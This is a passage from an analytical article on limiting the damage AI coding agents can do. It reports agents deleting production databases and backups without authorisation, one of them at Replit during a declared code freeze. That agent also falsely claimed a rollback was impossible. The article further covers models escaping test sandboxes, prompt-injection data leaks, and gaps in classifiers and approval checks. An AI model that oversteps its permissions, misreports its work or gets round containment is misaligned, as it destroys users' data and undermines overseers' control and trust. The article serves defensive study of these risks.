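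Such access usually does no harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes an unnamed company where three developers had switched off approvals to work faster. Their agents could also reach production databases. Two of the agents each deleted a production table, but both tables were temporary ones that the developers had meant to rebuild. The company's reviewers correctly found the deletions authorised and harmless. But those agents had much the same access and autonomy as the one at PocketOS, and reviewing each deletion would not have shown how much else they could have deleted.

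### The outage and the recovery

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still charging some newer customers who no longer had an account in the restored database.

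Crane reported that, by the time he wrote, his customers were working again from the old backup, with three months of data missing, and he had waited 30 hours for an answer from Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* instead describes a 30-hour outage.

Railway recovered the database within a week and reported that PocketOS had all its data back. Besides the backups that customers set up, Railway keeps copies at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Kaya and colleagues attribute the recovery to Railway's own backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable", which suggests that some may have survived, but Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Either way, Crane could not restore the ordinary backups himself when he needed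 them.

A customer can't rely on a copy that the provider has not promised to restore. Railway told the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April that the loss was permanent, and the thread ends without a recovery. The off-site copy limited PocketOS's final loss, but the company went through the weekend without it.

Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours, as deletions on the website already did. It also delayed the deletion of backups. This would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed the loss within minutes. But a company that closes for the weekend could miss a deletion made on Friday afternoon, because the 48 hours would end on Sunday afternoon. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway also promised to reassess its token permissions. Customers asked for tokens with narrower permissions in a forum thread that sungkhum began, *Any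 changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. The delay makes one kind of deletion reversible, but a program with an account-wide token can still do many other things, such as change settings or read customer data, and a delay can't reverse the disclosure of that data.

### Replit and the code freeze

An earlier case had shown that written instructions don't guarantee what an agent will do. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and had told the agent many times to do nothing without permission. The agent deleted the application's production database anyway. It then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

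The agent had access to production and was told not to change it, but nothing enforced that instruction, so the freeze did not reduce the blast radius. The rollback limited the permanent damage because Replit's platform kept the earlier state regardless of what the agent did or wrote. An agent's report of what can be recovered is no more reliable than its explanation of what it did, and if Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

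Wang and colleagues rebuilt this case with a database shared between the application's tests and its live site. The user reports a broken search feature, and if the agent runs the usual tests after fixing it, it wipes 1,206 production records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database instead, none of 15 runs lost any records. Two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, were tried only a few times but asked for permission every time, so a developer using one of them today might well be safer than these results suggest.

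Kaya and colleagues compare Replit and PocketOS with a third case. In February 2026, a coding agent ran a command that removes cloud infrastructure, using an outdated list of what existed. It deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, along with its automatic backups. Amazon restored the data a day later from an internal copy held by its support staff. In all three cases, the data was recovered from a copy that the agent could not reach.

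Their experiments show why the location of a backup matters. Across nine kinds of database with default settings, the agents caused permanent data loss in 392 runs. In 215 of these, they destroyed only a backup table kept beside the original. Often the agent had been told to remove everything not on a list, and the backup was not on it. In 61 runs, the agent was trying to free disk space, and the backup was an obvious thing to delete because it was a large duplicate.

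A separate test applied scripted mistakes to four database systems, with no model involved. Without a prepared backup, 68 of 80 mistakes permanently destroyed protected data, but none did when there was a backup made by the database maker's recommended method. The researchers took the backup just before each mistake, so there was no newer data to lose, but a real company would have lost whatever it had added since its last backup. In their runs with agents, narrower permissions helped much less on some systems. On PostgreSQL, agents permanently lost original records in 4.9 per cent of runs whether or not their permissions were narrowed, because the narrower login still had to be able to delete rows.

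### Is the model or the access at fault?

Crane mainly blamed Railway and Cursor, and left discussion of the model's responsibility for a later article. He wrote that system prompts "are advisory, not enforcing". Abdelwahab agreed that Railway's API should have had an undo, but also argued that agents misread tasks and continue after a mistake when a person would stop and ask. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an analysis of how insurers might assess such losses, largely agrees with Crane. Rules against touching production reportedly existed, but neither the token nor the way the backups were stored enforced them.

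There are good reasons to blame the model. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and most engineers would have asked a colleague before using a password from an unrelated file to destroy a disk. Companies routinely give staff dangerous access because some jobs require it, and rely on their judgement. Models also differ in judgement. In the tests by Kaya and colleagues, the share of runs with permanent loss ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 per cent depending on the model, and it varied about as much between databases. Better models also avoid some mistakes. Wang and colleagues found 23 rebuilt incidents in which older or weaker models caused the harm and five current ones did not.

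Clear instructions can also help a good deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and counted how often they did things nobody had authorised. Claude Code did so in 17.1 per cent of runs when the request didn't state the limits, and in none of the matching runs when the request stated them.

The same research also supports the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 1.1 per cent of runs in one agent program, which asked before continuing, and in 27.7 per cent of runs in another. Wang and colleagues attribute 75 per cent of the variation in harm between their tests to the environment and task, and only 2 per cent to the model. When they reran the incidents a model repeated most, with the rule restated in the user's message, the agents still caused harm in 67 to 80 per cent of runs. A warning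 that named the hazard and its consequence worked better, cutting harm to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but some models still caused harm in up to 62 per cent of runs.

The 75 per cent figure comes from comparing over a hundred very different situations but only five fairly similar current models, so the situations had much more room to vary. Adding weak models from a few years ago would probably have raised the model's share. The figure also can't be used to divide blame for a single deletion. The one at PocketOS required both a bad choice by the agent and a token that allowed it.

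The stronger argument for blaming access design is that the token would have permitted the deletion whichever model PocketOS had used. Crane had already followed much of the usual advice to use a better model by choosing Claude Opus 4.6 over Cursor's cheaper options. Three months later, the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security site. The developer's backups saved only part of the data.

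## How Anthropic limits what Claude can reach

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an Anthropic model, although it ran in another company's coding tool. In May 2026, a month after the deletion, Anthropic described how it limits agents in three of its own products. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but by May its developers routinely worked with Claude at that level of access.

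### Rarer failures, larger damage

Anthropic says that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the possible damage has grown because the models can do more and people give them more access.

Tests support the claim about likelihood. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5, released five months earlier. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and a model that suspects a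 test may behave better than it would at work.

The drop from 39 to 3.1 per cent is a factor of about 13. If damaging failures in real work became rarer by the same factor while the agent's access grew from a $10,000 project to a $1 million service, the expected loss would be about eight times as large.

Anthropic finds that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at getting round restrictions, often ones nobody thought to write down. Its staff have seen Claude escape a sandbox to finish a task, and later in 2026 agents broke into outside organisations during tests.

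### Mythos Preview and its successors

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that the blast radius of its model Claude Mythos Preview was too large for general release. Much of the concern was about cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in later tests, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed weakness in Windows. Limiting which files one agent can open would not have been enough, because the harm could come from anyone who used the model.

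On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a model in the same class, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for everyone. Its classifiers, programs that recognise certain kinds of request, passed risky questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set them to err on the side of caution and reported that they acted in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic keeps data from both versions for 30 days to help it detect new kinds of attack, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

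Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Classifiers make misuse less likely, but the underlying model is as capable as before and will answer any request that gets past them. EPA would class the classifiers as active safeguards and leave them out of a worst-case calculation.

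Anthropic had also expected wider release to become safer as defenders repaired important systems, which would reduce the damage itself. This seems to be happening, though newer models still find more to repair. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that each round of searching with Claude had left fewer bugs. But Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1.

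The November release kept the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust, but fewer blocks could mean either that the classifiers raise fewer false alarms or that they miss more real dangers.

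### Three designs

Anthropic relies heavily on containment, which means restricting what its agents can do instead of checking each action. The company's three products do this differently.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What it can reach | What it can't reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in the session and services the user connects | The user's own computer | No lasting workspace |
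| Claude Code, with its sandbox | The developer's computer | It can read files and change those in the project folder | It can't change other files or use the network without permission | Exceptions need setting up, and the user must understand commands |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user chooses and services the user connects | Other files and stored passwords | Slower to start, and hard for security software to monitor |

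A container is a walled-off environment on a shared computer. The one in claude.ai lasts for a single session, so a bad command can destroy little of value to the user. Anthropic mainly wants to protect its own servers and isolate customers from one another. But if a user connects an email account, the container does not protect the messages in that account.

Claude Code is much less useful to programmers without access to their real files and tools. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed one, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox enforced by the computer's operating system. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network, because an agent with free use of the network could send out passwords it had read, and an agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox.

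This sandbox might not have hidden the token that PocketOS's agent found, because it restricts reading less than writing. But it should have blocked the deletion request to Railway unless the developer had allowed that address. A part of Claude Code outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it, so a tired user or a persuasive hidden instruction can get a command to run without it.

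Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a programmer's commands. It uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user chooses which folders Cowork can see and can make them read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. The last option presumably still lets an agent ruin a document by overwriting it.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. So Anthropic moved the agent's control program outside and kept only the code that the agent runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic believes this had little effect on security. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because some needed to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators at companies that use Cowork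 now have to decide which of those tools to trust.

The virtual machine also hides the agent from the security software that many companies use to watch their computers. Administrators can collect its logs afterwards but can't monitor it live in the same way.

### Approval fatigue

The alternative to containment is to ask a person before each risky action. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93 per cent of these requests and paid less attention as requests accumulated, much as Citigroup's traders got used to dismissing warnings. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless.

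Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97 per cent and reports a more direct test. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent.

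| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if the two checks had been independent. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so adding a person to auto mode would have helped less than expected from the 13.6 per cent.

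The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. People protecting their own database might look harder. But the testers also refused less often as sessions went on, as they would if they were tiring. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. People can still pay attention when a request seems worth reading. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

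Anthropic's sandbox cut permission requests by 84 per cent. This figure comes from the company's own staff, and it doesn't show whether people judged the remaining requests any better.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode catches about 83 per cent of "overeager" actions, in which Claude goes beyond what the user authorised. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* bases this figure on 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

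The classifier has two stages, a quick filter and then a closer check of whatever the filter stops. The filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of overeager actions and stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the miss rate to 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed far more.

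In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given the result with the testers, this advice makes sense only if requests for review are rare enough for someone to read them properly.

### What got past the limits

Two of the failures Anthropic learned most from involved routes it had left open. In one case, Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needed to work. But that service did more than Cowork needed, and an outside researcher reported that an attacker could use it to obtain a user's files. The data got out even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic had treated the approved list as a list of places, but it now assumes that approving an address permits everything an agent can do there. It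 also checks whose account a request uses as well as where the request is going.

The other failure came in an internal test in February 2026, when a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. Claude sent out confidential login details in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's safeguards are designed to catch departures from what the user wants. Here the instructions came from the user, so only limits on Claude's access to files or the network would have helped.

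Even ordinary prompt injection is more likely to succeed when an attacker can keep trying. On one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time with a single attempt, but 5 to 6 per cent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

Anthropic also found that well-established components worked while its own additions failed. One of these additions was the faulty check on Cowork's network traffic. In three other cases, Claude Code acted on material in a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Established components are a reasonable choice because they have survived years of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also points companies towards established controls in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). But even with ready-made components, a company still has to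 decide what its particular agent may contact, and Anthropic's mistakes were in the code that made such decisions.

Anthropic has published the code for the Claude Code sandbox, so outsiders can inspect it. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account and complained that makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to decide which routes to close. It lists three properties:

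- **A:** The agent can process untrustworthy material, such as email from strangers.
- **B:** It can get at sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in one session. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, calls the rule a generalisation of Willison's "lethal trifecta". Meta's rule covers damage as well as the data theft covered by Willison's version, because property C includes changing things.

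An agent that manages someone's inbox has all three. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, but then it couldn't deal with new customers. Without access to private data, it could only manage a test inbox. The most practical choice is probably to let it read everything and have the user approve each message to a new recipient, but that brings back the problem of approval fatigue.

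An agent's combination of capabilities can also change during a session. It might search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens private files. Hidden instructions from a web page could still mislead it, but it couldn't send the files out.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. PocketOS's agent could reach and change a production system, but there is no sign that it was following hidden instructions from outside. It could have met the rule and still deleted the database. One of Meta's own examples is a coding agent that can also reach and change production systems, with little human approval, as long as it reads only vetted material. It is also hard to know whether material is trustworthy. In Anthropic's February test, the harmful instructions came from an employee.

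### Guidance from six national agencies

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States took a more cautious position. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest looking for alternatives to an agent, such as dropping a repetitive process that has little value. Kletz gave chemical companies similar advice about dangerous substances.

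The agencies recommend that organisations using agents isolate them to limit the blast radius and keep a way to restore an earlier state. Agents should not be able to alter their own logs. A person should approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting important records, and the system's designers should decide which actions need approval. If an agent decided for itself when to ask, the approval step would fail whenever the agent misjudged the danger. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

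Anthropic's use of Claude inside the company goes beyond low-risk tasks. The agencies were writing for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, who often have more to lose than Anthropic and less expertise in AI. But judging whether a task is low-risk is unreliable, since the task at PocketOS looked low-risk. The agencies' advice on access would have protected PocketOS better than their advice on choosing tasks.

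### Do tight limits make agents useless?

claude.ai's container limits the harm Claude can cause, but it also limits what Claude can do for the user, since an agent can't edit a file it can't open. Anthropic concedes that sandboxes are "high-maintenance", because each new ability needs setting up. People also turn off protection that gets in their way, so a strict limit may protect them less than a looser one they leave on. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

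Anthropic argues that firm limits can make an agent more useful, because its owner can leave it to work alone. Inside the Claude Code sandbox, the agent can run most commands without asking permission. The company reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, although teams that chose it may differ from those that didn't.

How much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness also depends on where the limit is set. An agent that only answers questions about a database is just as useful if it can't change the records. Suppose another agent pays refunds from an account holding $500,000. It normally pays about $3,000 a day, and 95 per cent of refunds are under $100. Its owner could cap each refund at $100 and the daily total at $5,000. The agent would still handle 95 per cent of requests, and the most it could lose in a day would be 1 per cent of the account.

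Some jobs don't have such a wide gap between normal use and disaster. An agent that repairs a live service may need to restart all of it, so a cap that blocked a full restart would also block the repair. Meta also expects some popular uses won't fit its rule, such as an agent that works in the background, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether a second AI agent could give the approval instead. That would remove the interruption, but an agent with all three properties would then depend on a reviewer that, like auto mode, misses some dangerous actions.

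## Attempts to measure an agent's blast radius

Meta's Rule of Two sorts agents by what they can reach, but doesn't estimate how much damage each could do. Several researchers have tried to quantify that damage. An owner could use such an estimate to compare agents or set a limit, but it always depends on somebody's judgement of how bad different outcomes are.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers studied a similar problem before language models could use tools. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need another for everything else in the room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for one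 general penalty, which they subtract from the reward at each step:

total reward = r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the agent has moved the world away from some baseline, and β sets how heavily side effects count.

The simplest version of d depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred, because the agent can't undo either. Krakovna's team proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over every situation the agent could have brought about. Suppose a room holds 100 vases, and a situation is any combination of broken and intact ones. Breaking one vase rules out the half of those combinations in which it is intact.

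- One vase broken: d = 0.5
- Two vases: d = 0.75
- A hundred vases: d is almost 1

The penalty now rises with the damage, but the penalty for breaking all 100 vases is only twice the penalty for breaking one. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related measure, attainable utility, based on how well the agent could still achieve a set of other goals. If there is a separate goal of keeping each vase intact, and all the goals count equally, the penalty is 0.01 for breaking one vase and 1 for breaking all of them. Whether each broken vase adds the same amount to the penalty therefore depends on the goals the designer chooses.

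The agent's behavior also depends on the baseline. If the designer compares the world with how it was at the start, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test world, the agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. Comparing the world with what would have happened without the agent causes a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by simulating what would happen next to catch delayed damage. With this baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility worked in their tests. But the test worlds were grids small enough for a computer to list every situation, which can't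 be done for a company's computer systems.

These penalties are part of the agent's objective, so a large enough reward outweighs them. This is deliberate, because some tasks can't be done without breaking something. But if β is 10, breaking the first vase incurs a penalty of 5 points, and the agent will break it for any shortcut that earns more than that. A limit outside the agent, such as a sandbox, holds however much the agent would gain by crossing it. But somebody has to decide in advance what the limit should block, whereas the penalty was meant to cover harms that nobody had listed.

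*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, gives a theoretical reason not to rely on predicting what an agent will do. It describes an agent told to run a program and, if the program ever finishes, delete everything on the computer. Predicting whether the agent will delete everything requires predicting whether the program will finish, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no method can do this for every program. The proof only rules out a method that works for every conceivable agent, so a tester might still predict a particular one quite well. But the owner doesn't need this prediction if the agent's login can't delete anything.

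### Scoring the damage an agent does

Security tests usually report an attack-success rate, the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the agent to do something harmful. This rate counts a badly worded draft and a deleted code repository as one success each. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces a test called DamageFlow that also scores the size of the damage. The test runs agents in sandboxed copies of systems such as email and code repositories, attacks them with methods such as prompt injection, and checks what changed. It scores each unauthorised change on how sensitive the data or system was, how serious the action was, how far the effects spread, and how much recovery would cost.

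In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attacks succeeded against two agents at the same rate, 20 per cent, but one agent's damage score was 89 times the other's. A buyer who saw only the success rates would have thought the agents equally safe.

How much a reader can rely on the figure of 89 depends on how the test combines the four parts. Suppose a reviewer rates four incidents from 1 to 10 on each part, then either adds or multiplies the ratings.

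| Incident | Sensitivity | Impact | Spread | Recovery cost | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong draft message | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Deleted code repository | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 1,296 |
| Leaked customer record | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 22 | 324 |
| Altered price list | 3 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 22 | 432 |

The deleted repository is worse than the draft message on every part, so any sensible method will rank it as worse. But its score is 3 times as high if the reviewer adds the parts and 81 times as high if the reviewer multiplies them. The leaked record and the altered price list tie when the parts are added, but the leak scores worse, by 31 to 25, if sensitivity is counted twice, and the price list scores worse, by 31 to 24, if impact is counted twice. An owner should therefore look at the four parts separately or convert them into something with a fixed meaning, such as the cost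 of repair in dollars.

DamageFlow also differs from the usual sense of blast radius because it scores what an agent did in the tests, rather than what it could do. If an agent could delete every customer record but never does so in 80 scenarios, that ability doesn't affect its score. The same paper proposes BlastGuard, a protective system that tries out risky actions before allowing them, and it also scores the damage from blocked actions. This is closer to measuring what could happen, but it covers only what the agent attempted. With BlastGuard, agents kept 87.5 per cent of their usefulness on harmless tasks.

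*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) avoids weighted sums by grading only the worst action in each run, on a scale that goes up to level 6. Deleting a file that the system can't restore is level 3. Sending private material to an outside address and then deleting the record of the message is level 6. Using this scale, the researchers found that a defence with an attack-success rate of zero had still let an agent act outside the area its task covered. Grading the worst action is closer to measuring blast radius than taking an average. But irreversibly deleting a hundred files gets the same grade as deleting one, which is the problem Krakovna's team had with the vases.

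Even a simple count of successful attacks can be unreliable. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports results from scoring the same recorded runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7 per cent when any use of the tool the attacker wanted counted as a success, but 1.2 per cent when the scorer also checked what the agent had done with the tool. The first method can count an ordinary email to a colleague as a successful attack, even though the agent leaked nothing. DamageFlow should avoid this mistake because it checks the changes that result from the agent's actions.

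### A budget for harm

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes giving an agent a damage budget in advance, rather than scoring the damage afterwards. Each resource has a weight between 0 and 1. A program outside the model adds up the weights as the agent acts and blocks any action that would take the total over the budget. If the budget is 1.0 and the first action uses 0.5, the agent can still take an action that uses 0.4, but not one that uses 0.6. The limit applies to the total, unlike in the original MCAS, which limited each activation separately.

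By default, the cost comes from three ratings:

cost = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope means how many people or systems an action could affect. The table shows Muruaga's example ratings, and the last column weights sensitivity at 0.6 and the other two factors at 0.2 each.

| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Default cost | Cost with other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
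| Calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Email to an outsider | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

With a budget of 0.85, the default weights let the agent use the customer record but not the database. The other weights do the reverse. A company could defend either set of weights, so the program may enforce the budget perfectly and still protect the wrong resource.

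The scores counted against the budget also have to add up the way harm does. At 0.14 each, seven calendar entries total 0.98, which is more than the production database. An agent with a budget of 1.0 could destroy the database with its first action, while one that only rearranged meetings would have to stop after seven changes. Cutting the budget to 0.87 would protect the database but leave the meeting agent with only six changes. Muruaga separately requires approval for single actions with a high enough impact, and the owner would have to rely on that rule to stop the deletion.

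Leaking the same file twice is hardly worse than leaking it once, so adding the two harms together overstates the damage. Adding can also understate it. An encrypted file and its key might count for 0.3 each against the budget and fit easily within it, but an attacker who gets both can read everything in the file. To deal with such cases, Muruaga lists forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential documents and then sending something outside the company. In one set of tests, the complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9 per cent got through when Muruaga removed a single pair.

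Another test assumed that the attacker had already taken control of the model. Muruaga inserted the harmful tool call directly, after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted. The success rate for data theft fell from between 75 and 100 per cent, depending on the type of attack, to zero, and the rate for destructive attacks fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent. In separate tests, the share of users' tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approvals. These are good results, but they come mostly from the forbidden combinations and from checking each action against the declared task. There is less evidence for the budget itself, mainly 99 simulated chains of delegation and a few attacks that Muruaga designed.

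Muruaga also proves that when agents pass work down a chain, no agent can reach more than the one before it. By default, each agent's limit is 70 per cent of the previous one's. From a budget of 1.0, the second agent has at most 0.7, which rules out the last three resources in the table. The proof requires every agent in the chain to use the same costs and to inherit what earlier agents have spent. It covers only a single chain. If the first agent delegates to ten others in parallel, they need to share one budget, or their ten limits of 0.7 will allow a total of 7.0.

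The budget and the record of past actions also reset each session, so an agent can read a file in one session and send it out in the next. Muruaga acknowledges this limitation. Citigroup's $4 billion basket limit had a similar gap.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) uses "blast radius" to mean the distance between two actions in a company's structure. Actions in different departments are 0.5 apart, and actions in different teams of one department are 0.125 apart, before a multiplier of up to 2 for sensitivity. The measure is meant to find agents whose permissions could combine across departments. It doesn't measure harm. Reading a database and deleting it are at distance zero because both actions concern the same resource.

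### Probability, severity and reach

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the money they would lose, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this formula to agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Blast radius here means only what a harmful action could reach, such as a number of records or accounts. The probability depends on how many steps the agent takes. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is:

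1 − (1 − h)^T

With a 0.001 chance per step:

- 100 steps: 9.5 per cent
- 200 steps: 18.1 per cent

Doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles this probability, because some runs that go wrong in the second hundred steps had already gone wrong in the first. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the steps raises it "super-linearly", meaning that the probability more than doubles. That could happen if each step were riskier than the one before, for instance because the agent kept reading more untrustworthy material, but their formula assumes a constant risk.

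Severity depends on how much of the damage can be repaired. If staff notice 80 per cent of harmful actions in time and can reverse half of those, they recover 40 per cent of the loss on average. If each leaked file costs the hypothetical company with 200,000 case files $100 before any recovery, it costs $60 after. For an agent that takes 100 steps and can open every file, the expected harm is about 0.095 × $60 × 200,000, or $1.1 million. If the agent's login opens only one file, the expected harm is less than $6.

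Estimating an agent's risk by multiplying the averages of three factors can give a figure that is far too low, because an attack tends to worsen all three at once. It makes a harmful action more likely and the damage harder to detect, and it may give the agent access to more systems.

| | Chance of a harmful action | Loss per record | Records within reach | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary session | 5% | $10 | 100 | $50 |
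| Session under attack | 50% | $50 | 10,000 | $250,000 |
| Average over all sessions | 6.35% | $11.20 | 397 | $7,549 |

Multiplying the first three averages in the bottom row gives $282, about a twenty-seventh of the true figure. In Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation, the true figure was 2.1 times the product of the averages, and attacks caused 98 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of cases. They chose the inputs for illustration, so these numbers don't describe any real system.

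Even a correct expected harm can hide the worst case. The two agents at the start both had an expected loss of $1,000 per task. Nagaraj and Lee also use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. In the worst 1 per cent of tasks, agent B loses $10,000 each time. Agent A loses $10 million in one in a hundred of those tasks and nothing in the rest, an average of $100,000. Expected shortfall separates the two agents, but agent A's figure is still only a hundredth of what it could lose. Over the worst 0.01 per cent of tasks, agent A's expected shortfall is the full $10 million. Choosing the cutoff for the worst cases again requires judging which failures are too rare to count.

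Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data. A bank can cover a bad loan from its reserves, but no reserve can make leaked data private again. Their proof assumes that a reviewer can't stop the irreversible action before it happens. This assumption fits monitoring that raises an alarm afterwards, but not a system that holds each message until a person approves it.

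Shi and colleagues propose combining likelihood and damage differently. They would divide a score for how far the agent can be trusted at that moment by a score for how destructive the action could be. The action would be allowed if the result were high enough and blocked if it were too low, and a person would decide the cases in between. A sufficiently trusted agent could then do almost anything, so how well the rule protects people depends on how accurate the trust score is.

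### Damage that spreads before a stop takes effect

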